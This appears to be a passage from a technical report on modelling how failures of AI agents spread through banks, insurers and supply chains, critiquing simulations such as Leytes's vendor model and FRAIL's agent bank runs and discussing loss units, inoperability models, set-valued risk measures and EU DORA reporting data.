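An insurance policy has the four properties that made the interbank loan convenient: both sides hold the contract, its limit is an amount of money, both sides know the limit in advance, and the insurer can't owe more than the limit on that policy. The customer can lose more than the limit, but the limit makes it possible to include the insurer in a clearing model in the same way as a bank.

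Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies from the discussion of common faults has $200 million when claims of $1 billion arrive. If all claims rank equally, each customer receives 20% of what it is owed. A manufacturer with a valid claim of $100,000 gets $20,000 and has to find the other $80,000 itself. If it can't, it may fail to pay its suppliers, and Eisenberg and Noe's equations would give each supplier's loss.

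The chance that an insurer's premiums will cover its claims and costs depends on the pricing formula. Xu and colleagues simulated whether premiums would do so over a single period, without drawing on other capital. Premiums were sufficient in 4.5% of trials when the formula gave too little weight to bad outcomes. They were sufficient in 79.8% when the premium also included the full average loss in the worst 5% of cases, but fewer customers were willing to pay it. Customers who go uninsured for this reason bear their own losses, which do not appear in the insurer's accounts.

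### From a compromised vendor to an interbank loss

A bank can also lose money because an AI service it uses goes wrong, and those losses can reach other banks through ordinary loans. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates this with 60 AI vendors, 220 banks and 1,400 interbank loans, all of them synthetic. The process has three steps, which repeat every simulated day:

1. A compromised vendor infects each vendor that shares a customer with it, with probability 0.10. Each infected vendor has an 18% chance of recovering.
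2. Infected vendors impair the banks that use them. Impairment runs from 0 to 1, and each successful hit adds between 0.10 and 0.35.
3. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.40, its lenders suffer a loss on their loans to it.

The loss in the last step is

loan × *η* × impairment

If the borrower has defaulted, the formula replaces its impairment with 1. A lender defaults when its total losses exceed 94% of its regulatory capital.

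The formula converts harm into money using *η*, which Leytes sets at 0.55 without giving a source. This is a plausible loss given default for a borrower that has defaulted, not far from the 45% in the Basel rules, but it is much harder to justify for a bank that is still paying its debts. Suppose half of bank B's AI-supported operations are in trouble and B owes C 50. The formula assigns C a loss of 50 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 13.75, whether or not B has lost any money. DebtRank also writes down loans to banks that haven't defaulted, but it starts from lost net worth, which is already a sum of money.

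The value of *η* should matter a great deal, because it plays the same role as Furfine's assumed loss rate. Leytes tests how the results respond to slower repairs, denser lending and customer withdrawals, but not to a different *η*.

When the failure starts at a top vendor, an average of 8.1 banks default and the system loses $1,612 billion. A medium-sized vendor causes an average loss of $194 billion, and a small one causes none. If vendors take twice as long to recover, the loss from a top vendor rises by 45%. Leytes gives no formula for the total and warns that none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution.

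Lending limits could also change the outcome. If every lender kept to the Basel limit of 25% of Tier 1 capital per borrower, then with *η* at 0.55 a borrower's default would cost the lender about 14% of its capital, and seven borrowers would have to default for the lender to fail. The average bank in the simulation has made only about six loans, so the defaults must come from banks with many more loans than average or with loans above the limit.

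### Checking the units

The formula for the second step has a different problem. The probability that an infected vendor impairs a bank on a given day is

*β* × ( *s* / *A* ) × (0.5 + *d* )

where *β* is 6, *s* is the share of the bank's AI-driven operations that pass through the vendor, *A* is the bank's assets and *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much the bank depends on AI. A share has no unit, but Leytes measures assets in billions of dollars. The result is therefore "per billion dollars", which can't be a probability. If someone entered the same assets in millions, every result would be a thousand times smaller.

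The table applies the formula to banks that each send 10% of their AI operations through an infected vendor, using Leytes's figures for each group's assets and AI dependence.

| Bank | Assets | Daily "probability" of impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Average global bank | $2,341 billion | 0.03% |
| Average regional bank | $214 billion | 0.28% |
| Average community bank | $10.2 billion | 5.4% |
| Smallest possible community bank | $0.4 billion | 138% |

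Banks that depend equally on a vendor should face a similar chance of trouble. Here a community bank's chance is almost 200 times a global bank's, and for the smallest banks it exceeds 100%.

The formula doesn't fit the reported results either. An average global bank needs at least two hits to reach the threshold of 0.40. Even if all its vendors stayed infected for 30 days and their shares added up to 1, the expected number of hits would be only about 0.09. Yet in the case study that Leytes describes, several global banks cross the threshold within about a week. The simulation program presumably doesn't use the printed formula. The units would cancel if *s* were an amount in dollars, such as the value of the business a vendor handles for the bank.

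### Charging the loss to the bank first

A modeller can trace the effect of a vendor's fault on the interbank market without using *η*. The modeller would estimate what the fault costs the bank itself, for example in extra fraud or missed payments, and subtract that from the bank's net worth. The clearing model would then calculate the losses passed on to other banks.

In the three-bank example, B had a net worth of 15 before the shock to A. If a faulty fraud-screening service costs B 10, B's owners absorb the loss and C receives its 50 in full. If the fault costs B 20, B's owners lose 15 and C loses 5. The losses add up to the original cost in both cases, so the accounting check still works, and the calculation doesn't require guessing how an impaired service affects the value of a loan.

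The remaining quantity to estimate is the cost to B. It is the same kind of number as the severities in the insurance model, and it is just as uncertain for wrong outputs. But a bank can later check its estimate of the cost against its own accounts, which it can't do for an impairment of 0.5 because no account records one.

### Agents that trade

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that autonomous AI could amplify market swings and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). One concern is that many agents may respond to similar information.

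When agents own shares, the share price can be used to measure the effect of their behaviour in money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulates a market in which agents read a headline and decide whether to sell. With 400 agents that use a DeepSeek model, the share price falls by 8.2% and the agents' investors lose 4.8% of their holdings, or $480 on a $10,000 account. Anyone else who owns the share also takes an 8.2% paper loss on it, even if they never used an agent or lent money to anyone who did.

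The simulation can also separate the agents' contribution from the original shock. In a crash that starts outside the group, the shock alone lowers the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents the fall is 12.9%, so they add 3.7 percentage points. Hard limits on what the agents may do, combined with a faster response, bring the fall back to 9.2%.

These amounts depend on how strongly the simulated price reacts to each sale and on how alike the agents are. In one test, all the DeepSeek agents wanted to sell after the headline, but 67% wanted to when each was told to act as a particular kind of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader. The simulation's 400 agents equal only about 0.3% of the agent-run trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, though they all trade the same share based on the same model's decisions.

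### Agents as bank depositors

Banking terms apply most literally when agents are a bank's depositors. Suppose a bank owes 15 depositors 10 each. It has 30 in cash and long-term assets worth 130, so its net worth is 10. If it must sell those assets early, it gets only 80% of their value.

The first three withdrawals use up the cash. For the fourth, the bank must sell assets worth 12.5 to raise 10, losing 2.5. Each further withdrawal costs another 2.5, so the seventh brings its net worth to zero and the eighth makes it insolvent. If it then sells everything, the seven remaining depositors share 54 of the 70 they are owed. Exposure is 10 per depositor, the bank defaults at the eighth withdrawal, and the recovery rate is 77%. Exposure and loss are both measured in money.

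The owners lose 10 and the depositors 16, although no outside shock hit the bank. The entire loss of 26 is the cost of selling early, much like the default costs in Rogers and Veraart's model. No agent failed in any of the senses discussed earlier. Each withdrawal was permitted and was a reasonable way to protect the depositor's money, so counting wrong outputs or harmful actions would not reveal the loss.

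*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, run with a framework called FRAIL. In each of twelve rounds, fifteen agents decide whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank pays withdrawals from cash first, then by selling assets at a discount. It survives if everyone stays, but fails if it can't pay a withdrawal or if its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes.

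The first set-up covered seven models, with five runs for each. The agents had no way to communicate or make agreements, but they brought down the bank in 77% of runs (27 of 35). With four of the models, the bank failed in all five runs. In a second set-up, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to one borrower as the loans fell due, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents ways to commit themselves. With *coalitions*, depositors could form a group whose members agreed to keep their money in the bank. Members could see each other's positions, vote to tell outsiders how much money the group had committed, and leave the group only after giving notice. Bank failures fell to 26% of runs, and the average withdrawal rate fell from 54% to 18%.

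Part of this effect is mechanical, because the software blocked withdrawals for as long as a commitment lasted. Joining was voluntary, but each new member reduced the number of agents that could start a run. Real depositors would need a contract or a regulator to enforce the same promise. Commitments worked when many agents made them early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank.

The best arrangement also depended on the type of debt. Coalitions did best in bank runs, but when lenders were deciding whether to renew loans, unpaid agreements organised by the borrower did better. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible total payoff for everyone and 1 is the best, those agreements reached 0.63 and coalitions 0.56. Paying agents to stay also reduced failures, but the payments used up what the bank or borrower gained. Averaged over all the experiments, the bank or borrower ended up about as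 well off as with no agreement.

Fu and colleagues chose the cash amounts and discounts so that the bank could survive or fail depending on what the agents did, so the 77% does not estimate how often agents would cause bank runs. In each trial, all fifteen depositors used the same model, which is an extreme case of common exposure. Depositors using different models might hesitate at different times and give the bank a better chance of surviving.

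Economists at the ECB, the euro area's central bank, concluded from simulations that financial stability may depend as much on the type of AI that investors use as on the state of the economy. In the simulations, AI investors decided whether to redeem their shares in a fund. Some learned by trial and error, as many trading programs do, while others were language models that reasoned from a written prompt.

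FRAIL's most useful feature for a contagion model may be that each agent states a probability of withdrawing, from which the program draws the action at random. These probabilities show how an agent's willingness to withdraw changes as the bank weakens, even in rounds when the agent happens to stay. A modeller could measure that response for each AI model and combine it with a bank's actual deposits and cash. The deposits would supply the amounts at risk, so only the agents' behaviour would have to come from experiments.

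## Loss without a common unit: service measures, vectors and what a model needs

The manufacturer's bad month included 18 hours of halted work, $10,800 in overpayments and 4,000 deleted supplier records. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no defensible rate converts losses like these into a single figure, and that agents therefore have no equivalent of bank capital. An insurer can put a price on any harm, but the company that suffers it may disagree.

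### What capital does, and why agents may lack it

B's net worth of 15 would have absorbed a loss of 15 from a bad loan, a fraud or a fire. Each dollar of capital a bank adds lowers its remaining need for capital by a dollar, a property called cash invariance. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital works this way because a bank's losses are measured in the same unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of any loss, and later income can make up for money lost now, and that harm from agents meets none of these conditions.

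One agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a reporting rule in the same run. Nagaraj and Lee see no rate for converting these losses into one another, and write that setting one anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

Companies protect themselves from their agents with safeguards such as human review, backups and narrow permissions. These safeguards can't replace each other. Backups can restore a database, which an extra reviewer can't do, but they can't recall an email. Each safeguard also helps less as a company adds more of it. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, adding review capacity reduced the 99th-percentile financial loss by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit once most risky actions were already under review.

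For irreversible harm they give a proof. Suppose an irreversible action costs at least *θ* and happens in a share *p* of runs. If backups and later detection can't undo it, then however much a company spends on them, the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is at least

*θ* × min( 1 , *p* / 0.01 )

With their values of $50,000 for *θ* and about 0.594% for *p*, this minimum is roughly $29,700. The assumed limit is $2,500, so only preventing the action can meet it.

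The proof assumes that human review can't stop the action either, which Nagaraj and Lee accept depends on how a company has set up its controls. If reviewers blocked 90% of these actions in advance, the minimum loss would fall to about $2,970, and at 95% it would be below the limit. But the simulated loss was well above the minimum, at about $148,000, because most of the payments were much larger than $50,000. Reviewers would have to block more than 98% of the actions to bring that loss below the limit.

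The contrast with banking is weaker than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. The irreversible harm in their simulation is a payment, and a company with enough cash can survive an $80,000 payment that it can't recall. Banks can't recover the lost part of a bad loan either, but capital lets them bear the loss. Irreversibility therefore rules out an equivalent of capital only where money is a poor remedy, as when an agent publishes someone's medical records.

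Banks also have buffers that can't replace each other. A bank with plenty of net worth can fail because it has run out of cash, which is why the Basel rules have separate requirements for capital and for liquid assets. The same rules make banks hold capital against operational risk, which includes losses from failed systems, fraud and lawsuits. If a bank's AI agent leaked customer records, that capital would help pay the resulting claims, but it would not measure or repair the harm to the customers. The objection that losses have no common unit is much stronger for that kind of harm.

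### Exchange rates that public bodies use

Governments often need to compare harms with money, and some publish the rates they use. The *value of lost load* is the value of a unit of electricity that customers want but can't get. The British government used about £17,000 per megawatt-hour, or £17 per kilowatt-hour, to decide how much generating capacity to secure. A kilowatt of new capacity cost about £47 a year and would save one kilowatt-hour in each hour of shortage. It was therefore worth buying if shortages would otherwise last longer than

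£47 / £17 = 2.8 hours a year

The government set its reliability standard at three hours.

That rate is an average over very different losses. The study behind it put the value about three times as high for small businesses as for households. It also found that people ask for much more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one, so the estimate depends on which of those amounts people are asked for. A 2024 study for the Texas grid operator put the value at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour, seven times the state's cap on wholesale prices.

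The *value of a statistical life* converts small risks of death into money. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2024. It applies to small risks spread over many people and does not entitle a company to cause a particular death by paying $13.7 million. People also dispute whether every life should count equally. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped using a 37% lower value for people over 70, after public protest.

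Even exposed records have a dollar rate. California's privacy law originally set damages of $100 to $750 per consumer for certain data breaches, and the state has since raised the amounts slightly for inflation. At the original rates, damages for a breach affecting 4,000 consumers would be between $400,000 and $3 million.

These examples show that public bodies can set exchange rates, give reasons for them and revise them. Nagaraj and Lee are still right that each rate contains a value judgement. A flat amount per consumer, for example, is the same for a leaked address as for a leaked diagnosis unless a court adjusts it. The rates also leave a lot of uncertainty. California's highest amount is 7.5 times its lowest, so anyone who uses the range should check whether their conclusion holds at both ends.

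### Counting lost service

Regulators can also measure the size of a failure without putting a price on it. The US Federal Communications Commission requires telephone companies to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes (the number of users multiplied by the minutes without service). An outage that affects 30,000 users for 30 minutes just meets both thresholds. One that affects a million users for 20 minutes comes to 20 million user-minutes but is too short to qualify.

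A provider of hosted models could count agent-minutes in the same way. If 2,000 agents stop for an hour, the total is 120,000 agent-minutes. Every minute counts equally, so an agent that sorts holiday photographs adds as much to the total as one that releases wages. The telephone rules partly address this with separate criteria for outages that affect emergency calls. Like the halt formula, the count misses silent failures.

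User-minutes measure a failure after it has happened. Yacov Haimes, Joost Santos and colleagues developed a way to calculate how lost service spreads from one system to another, called the inoperability input–output model. *Inoperability* is the share of a system's planned output that it fails to deliver, from 0 in normal operation to 1 when it has stopped completely. As Sellevåg explains in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences* (2021), the basic equation is

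*q* = *A*\**q* + *c*\*

Here *q* lists the inoperability of each system and *c*\* lists the initial disturbances. Each entry *a*\*ᵢⱼ of the matrix *A*\* is the fraction of system *j*'s inoperability that passes directly to system *i*. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*I* − *A*\*)⁻¹ *c*\* = (*I* + *A*\* + *A*\*² + …) *c*\*

This adds up the effects along every path, as REPA does. With loops, the sum has infinitely many terms, but it converges if every eigenvalue of *A*\* is below 1 in absolute value.

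Suppose the manufacturer's payment agents lose half a percentage point of output for every point that the supplier database loses. The database in turn loses 0.2 points for every point the payment agents lose, because those agents also keep it up to date. A fault then takes away 30% of the database's output. With D for the database and P for payments,

*q*(D) = 0.2 × *q*(P) + 0.3

*q*(P) = 0.5 × *q*(D)

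Putting the second equation into the first gives *q*(D) = 0.1 × *q*(D) + 0.3. The database is therefore 33.3% inoperable and payments 16.7%.

This calculation uses no prices, but the manufacturer can add them afterwards. If an hour of normal operation is worth $500 for payments and $100 for the database's other uses, the loss is $83.33 + $33.33 = $116.67 an hour. If payments were worth ten times as much, the total would rise to $866.67 and both percentages would stay the same. Santos (2006) and *Application of the inoperability input—output model (IIM) for systemic risk assessment* (Crowther and Haimes, 2005) both report inoperability and financial impact side by side in this way.

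### Where the inoperability coefficients come from

Sellevåg describes three ways to estimate the entries of *A*\*. The most direct is to trace the physical connections between systems, but this takes enormous effort in all but the simplest cases.

National accounts are much easier to get. With them, the formula reduces to the share of sector *i*'s output that goes to sector *j*. The accounts are in money, but the price of *i*'s output cancels, because doubling it would double both *i*'s sales to *j* and *i*'s total sales. A more serious problem is that this share measures how much *i* depends on *j* as a customer rather than as a supplier. An airport sells very little to power companies, so its coefficient would be tiny, even though a power cut can close it.

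The remaining method is to ask the people who run each system how an outage elsewhere would affect it, and to use a table to convert their answers into coefficients. "Some degradation" becomes 0.02 and a complete stop becomes 0.5, although on the physical definition a failure that is certain to stop another system has a coefficient of 1. A company that used the table for its agents should therefore check the numbers against a few real outages.

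Sellevåg applied the table to a fictitious country with 13 sectors. Each test disturbed one sector for twelve hours, then added up the inoperability of all sectors over time:

| Sector disturbed | Total in the first 12 hours | Total until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.953 | 9.398 |
| Electronic communications | 0.983 | 8.786 |
| Satellite services | 0.941 | 8.305 |
| Finance | 0.959 | 7.144 |

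An electricity failure has the largest total by the end, although it ranked third in the first twelve hours. But these totals weight every sector equally, so a loss of health care counts the same as an equal loss of port facilities. The satellite failure affects defence about four times as much as the electricity failure does. If a planner gave defence seven times the weight of other sectors, the satellite total would rise to about 10.1 and the electricity total to 9.8, which reverses their order. The inoperabilities would stay the same, so even a model that doesn't use money needs weights before anyone can add up its results.

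### An index for supply chains

Inoperability passes along each link in fixed proportion, but sometimes a single missing input stops everything. The payment agent can't pay anyone without the supplier's account number, however well the other systems are working. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by dividing each firm's inputs into essential and non-essential. A firm that has 40% of one essential input and 100% of the others can produce at most 40% of its normal output. Losing a non-essential input reduces output gradually. In one of the paper's examples, a hairdresser who has run out of shampoo can still cut hair.

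The simulation stops one firm and follows the effects to its customers, which lack inputs, and to its suppliers, which lose sales. The *economic systemic risk index* of the failed firm *i* is then

index of *i* = Σⱼ (firm *j*'s share of total sales) × (share of its output that *j* loses)

Suppose three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of total sales. The largest fails, the next loses 40% of its output and the smallest loses nothing. The index is

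0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.62

If the same firms had 10%, 60% and 30% of all employees, weighting by employment would give 0.34. Each firm loses the same output in both cases, and only the weights differ.

Diem and colleagues calculated the index for 91,595 Hungarian companies, using the links between them in value-added-tax records. Thirty-two companies had an index of about 0.23, so the failure of any one could affect about 23% of the network's output if nobody replaced its supply and demand. The figure was below 1% for 99.8% of companies. About a third of the 32 were small firms that supplied something critical to the others, much like the supplier lookup in the payment department.

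The result depends heavily on which inputs are essential. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as essential, 66 firms had an index of about 0.42, and when they treated none as essential, the group of very risky firms disappeared. They had to assign essential inputs by industry. A company could instead test its agents by removing one input at a time and seeing which tasks still finish.

The links can also change quickly. Only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still in that group a year later. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) uses six networks from Ecuador and Hungary to test how much changing who supplies whom could lower the index. A company could run a similar test on its agents' suppliers without pricing anything.

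The index still partly depends on money, because the tax records give the monetary value of each link and the model adds up different non-essential inputs in money. If consulting became more expensive relative to cleaning, losing a consultant would reduce a firm's modelled output by more. For a single essential input from one supplier, the price cancels, as it does in the national accounts.

### When the cascade depends on the unit

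In the inoperability model, somebody can choose the loss unit after the cascade is complete. The same is true of the adoption equation that Xie and colleagues use for false claims. Both calculate how far a failure spreads from probabilities or shares, and the loss comes afterwards:

total loss = Σᵢ (value of agent *i*'s work) × (how far agent *i* has failed)

Changing a value changes the total but not the list of agents that fail.

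Nagaraj and Lee have a contagion model of this kind too. If each agent in a large, randomly linked fleet has *c* links on average, and a compromise passes along each link with probability *t*, then one compromised agent leads to *b* = *c* × *t* others at first. When *b* is above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share *S* of the fleet, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

With 10 links per agent and a 15% chance per link, *b* is 1.5 and *S* is about 58%. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 15% of the fleet, but an attacker who gets into all four groups could still reach 58%. These percentages are the same whether each compromised agent costs $10 or exposes a thousand records.

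In the sequential bank models, by contrast, a bank fails when its losses exceed its net worth. The model compares the two at every step, so both must be in a common unit from the start. Diem and colleagues point out this difference between banks, which have buffers such as equity, and firms that combine many kinds of input.

Some networks of agents include companies with buffers like these. Suppose a small company runs the document-reading service for 40 customers and has $100,000 in cash but no insurance. One of its agents halts work for 20 hours and exposes the records of 300 people. The company owes refunds of $1,000 for each hour of the halt, plus damages for each person:

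| Damages per person | Refunds | Damages | Total | Does the company survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| $750 | $20,000 | $225,000 | $245,000 | No |

At the higher rate, 40 customers lose their reading service and some of them may fail in turn. Without a rate for records, a model can't compute who fails next, let alone the total loss.

Here the model needs the amount the company will actually have to pay. A leaked diagnosis may do far more than $750 of harm to the person concerned. Any harm the company doesn't have to pay for still belongs in the total loss, but it doesn't bring the company closer to bankruptcy. A careful model may therefore need two rates for the same record, one based on bills to determine which companies fail and a broader one to assess the damage afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee's objection applies mainly to the broader rate.

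Some buffers are measured in units other than money. Suppose an agent may make at most 20 calls to its language model per task, and every bad input leads to three extra calls. Seven bad inputs would require 21 extra calls, so the agent has to stop. Modeling this failure requires counting calls, but not converting them to dollars. Similarly, a backup that lasts two hours is a buffer measured in hours. A common unit is needed when different kinds of harm use up the same buffer, as refunds and damages did at the reading company.

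| Network | What makes the next party fail | What the cascade must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that copy each other's errors | Relying on a wrong output | Adoption probabilities |
| Agents that wait for a halted service | Missing inputs | Shares of normal output |
| Agents with a limit on calls or waiting time | Reaching the limit | Calls or hours |
| Companies and insurers that pay for agents' mistakes | Bills that exceed their funds | Money |
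| Agents with deposits in the same bank | Withdrawals that exhaust the bank's cash and assets | Money |

The manufacturer's four agents belong in the first two rows. The fourth row covers whether the manufacturer can still pay its suppliers after a bad month, which can be calculated with a clearing model once the bills are known.

Many real cascades would cross from one row to another. In Leytes's simulation, infections spread between AI vendors without any unit of loss, but a monetary unit becomes necessary when impaired banks start to cause losses for their lenders. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) also combines supply chains and finance, but for climate risks. A combined model has to convert to money at the point where a failure starts to use up somebody's funds.

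A safety rule can also make the spread of a failure depend on the unit of loss, even when the agents only copy each other's errors. Suppose the finance director switches off all agents once the estimated damage reaches $20,000. If the company counts each exposed record as $100, the agents stop after 200 records, and if it counts each one as $10, they stop after 2,000.

### Comparing safeguards without a fixed rate

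When the cascade doesn't need a common unit, a model can report its results as a *vector*, which here means a list of losses that each keep their own unit. Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between three safeguards and has estimated what each would leave in a bad year:

| Safeguard | Hours halted | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |

Safeguard 1 beats safeguard 2 at any exchange rate, because it leaves fewer halted hours and fewer exposed records. The choice between safeguards 1 and 3 does depend on the rate. If one exposed record is as bad as *v* hours of halted work, safeguard 3 is better when

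20 + 60*v* < 40 + 30*v*

which means when *v* is less than two-thirds. The manufacturer doesn't need the exact value of a record to decide, only whether it is worth more or less than two-thirds of an hour.

At $500 for an hour of invoice processing, the dividing line between safeguards 1 and 3 is about $333 per record. California's range of $100 to $750 includes that amount, so the law's lowest rate favours safeguard 3 and its highest favours safeguard 1. If the dividing line were $50 or $2,000, every rate in the range would favour the same safeguard, so calculating the line first shows whether the rate is worth debating.

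The manufacturer could also set separate limits instead of an exchange rate, say 35 hours and 50 records. All three safeguards exceed at least one of these limits. A fourth safeguard that leaves 32 hours and 48 records meets both, yet the manufacturer would not choose it by minimising a weighted sum, whatever the exchange rate. It has a lower total than safeguard 1 only if a record is worth less than 0.44 hours, and a lower total than safeguard 3 only if a record is worth more than one hour, and these conditions cannot both hold.

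A 2018 EU regulation on online services, since replaced, used limits of this kind. An incident was substantial if it caused more than 5 million lost user-hours, affected the data of more than 100,000 users, created a risk to public safety or life, or cost any one user more than €1 million. Nobody had to decide how many user-hours equal a leaked record. But an incident just above one limit counted as substantial even if it caused no other harm, while an incident just below every limit didn't count.

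### Sets of acceptable safeguards

A *set-valued risk measure* turns this approach around. Starting from what counts as an acceptable outcome, it gives every combination of protective measures that would achieve it. Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber (2015), in *Measures of Systemic Risk*, developed such a measure for banks. If *k* lists the capital each bank has now and *Y* is the outcome for the system, the risk is

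{ *m* : *Y* with capital *k* + *m* is acceptable }

where *m* lists the extra capital for each bank. In general *Y* is random, and the regulator has to decide which distributions of outcomes are acceptable.

The three-bank example makes a simple case. After the shock, A has 70 to meet debts of 100, and B ends up 3 short on its debt to C. Suppose a regulator only wants B to pay C in full. Since 60% of whatever A pays goes to B, extra capital *m*(A) for A and *m*(B) for B achieves this if

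0.6 × *m*(A) + *m*(B) ≥ 3

The regulator could give 3 to B, 5 to A, or 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. The risk measure is the set of all pairs that satisfy the inequality. No single total describes this set, because a total of 3 is enough if it all goes to B but not if it all goes to A. *Dual representations for systemic risk measures* (2016) shows that if only the sum mattered, the set and a single number would determine each other.

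Feinstein and colleagues also distinguish capital that banks hold in advance from the cost of a bail-out. If B's default used up another 2 in legal costs, compensating C afterwards would take 5, whereas giving B 3 beforehand would prevent the default. Every amount in their measure is money, and they use a set because it matters which bank has it, so their work does not show that a model can do without a common unit.

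Nagaraj and Lee use the same form, but their set contains the combinations of safeguards that keep each type of harm within its own limit and the probability of an irreversible event within another. In one simulation they varied the amount of human review and the strength of backups and similar controls, each on a scale from 0 to 3. About 53% of the combinations were acceptable. No combination with a review level below about 1 was acceptable, however good the backups were. Against a stronger attacker, the acceptable share fell to 38%.

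That 53% depends on how they measured financial harm. They applied their $2,500 limit to the 99th percentile, the loss that only 1% of runs exceed. When they applied it instead to the average loss in the worst 1% of runs, no combination of the two safeguards was acceptable, and they had to add a third, which makes irreversible actions impossible. Keeping the types of harm separate avoids the need for an exchange rate between them, but the result still depends on which statistic the limit applies to.

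Separate limits also don't account for whether different harms happen together. Suppose a company has one year in a hundred with a long halt and one year in a hundred with a large data leak. Whether each harm stays within its limit doesn't depend on whether both happen in the same year. But if they do, the company has to pay for both from the same cash and is more likely to fail. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation includes attacks that worsen several harms at once, so this is a real gap in their test.

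A fleet total can understate harm even when all the harm is of one type. For reversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee subtract what each agent's safeguards can absorb from the harm it could do, then add the results across the fleet. Suppose one agent could damage 1,000 records and its backups cover 400, while another could damage 200 and its backups cover 800. The gaps are 600 and −600, so the fleet total is zero. But the second agent's spare backup space doesn't protect the first agent's records, so 600 of them remain at risk. Counting negative gaps as zero before adding would give the correct total of 600.

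A company still has to choose one combination from the set. *Set-valued intrinsic measures of systemic risk* (2023) describes a regulator making this choice for bank capital. Feinstein and colleagues choose the combination with the lowest cost, using a price of capital for each bank. Nagaraj and Lee also minimise the cost of the safeguards. This requires prices for reviewers and backups, which a company can find out, but apparently not for the harms themselves.

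The limits imply such prices anyway. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the cheapest acceptable safeguards cost 8.88 in arbitrary units. Loosening the limit on data exposure would save 0.48 per point, and loosening the limit on compliance breaches would save 0.30 per point. A company that is content with both limits is therefore willing to spend 1.6 times as much to avoid the last point of data exposure as the last point of compliance breach. If its managers think a point of compliance breach is worse, they should change the limits.

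## Data: who can measure these quantities, and how precisely

In the examples, the manufacturer already knows figures such as the 40% of misread invoices that get past the approving agent. A real company would have to measure them. Banks get many of the equivalent numbers from their accounts and routine reports to supervisors. There is no comparable system for agents, but several existing sources provide some of the data required for a contagion model.

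### Logs inside one company

An execution log lists an agent's model calls, tool calls and messages. The manufacturer could use its logs to count the payments that depended on the supplier lookup and measure how long each halt lasted. It could also compare the permissions each agent used with those it held to find the unused part of the agent's reach.

Logs are least useful for detecting silent failures. If an agent misreads 1,200.00 on an invoice as 12,000, the log shows only 12,000, so the company has to keep the invoice and have somebody compare the two. Once the error is found, the log can show which agents read it. The log doesn't include losses unless the company adds them with rules like those of Xu and colleagues.

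The company can see all of its own logs, and the model provider can see some of the same activity. Trout and colleagues want providers to share part of this with insurers, including the model version, the tools an agent calls and how many requests the provider's filters block. An insurer could then notice if the company's agent had moved from answering questions to making payments.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes that supervisors or accredited auditors collect anonymised logs from many firms and search them for risks that no single firm could see. A contagion model would need to match one firm's output with the firm that relied on it, which anonymous totals don't allow. Giving each firm a permanent code name would make this matching possible while hiding the firm's identity.

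### Registers of suppliers

The nearest equivalent to a supervisor's table of interbank loans is the register of contracts required by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, each financial firm has had to record all its contracts for computing and communications services. An AI company whose agent assesses credit or trades for a bank may count as a supplier of such services, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

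The European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) explains that firms must give more detail about services that support critical or important functions, including any subcontractors. The Official Journal of the European Union (2024) sets out a template on which firms link and rank the suppliers in each supply chain. If a bank's document-reading service passed difficult scans to another company's model, this template could reveal the bank's dependence on that model.

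A firm sees only its own register, so, as *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues, it can't see when a whole sector depends on the same few models. The three EU financial supervisors can, because national authorities had to send them the registers by 30 April 2025, according to EIOPA's *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024). The supervisors used the registers to choose which technology providers to oversee directly, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

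The resulting list has 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

The registers could supply the links for a model of common exposure among financial firms. Leytes considers this kind of disclosure the hardest part of running the vendor simulation on real banks, and adds that vendors would need shared names for types of service. But a contract doesn't show what share of a bank's work would stop without the supplier, or how much the bank would lose from a wrong output. The manufacturer isn't a financial firm, so it doesn't have to keep such a register.

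### Incident reports

DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents to their national authority. A firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report giving the cause is due within a month of the fuller report. National authorities pass the details to the EU supervisors and the European Central Bank, while the public gets an anonymised annual summary.

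The first summary, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), counts 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm. Each firm affected by a shared failure reports it separately, so one fault at a large supplier can add dozens of incidents to the count. Suppose 100 reports came from one fault that hit 70 banks and 30 faults that each hit one bank. A model of common exposure would need to include 31 faults, one much larger than the rest, but the total of 100 reports doesn't show how many faults there were or how large each was.

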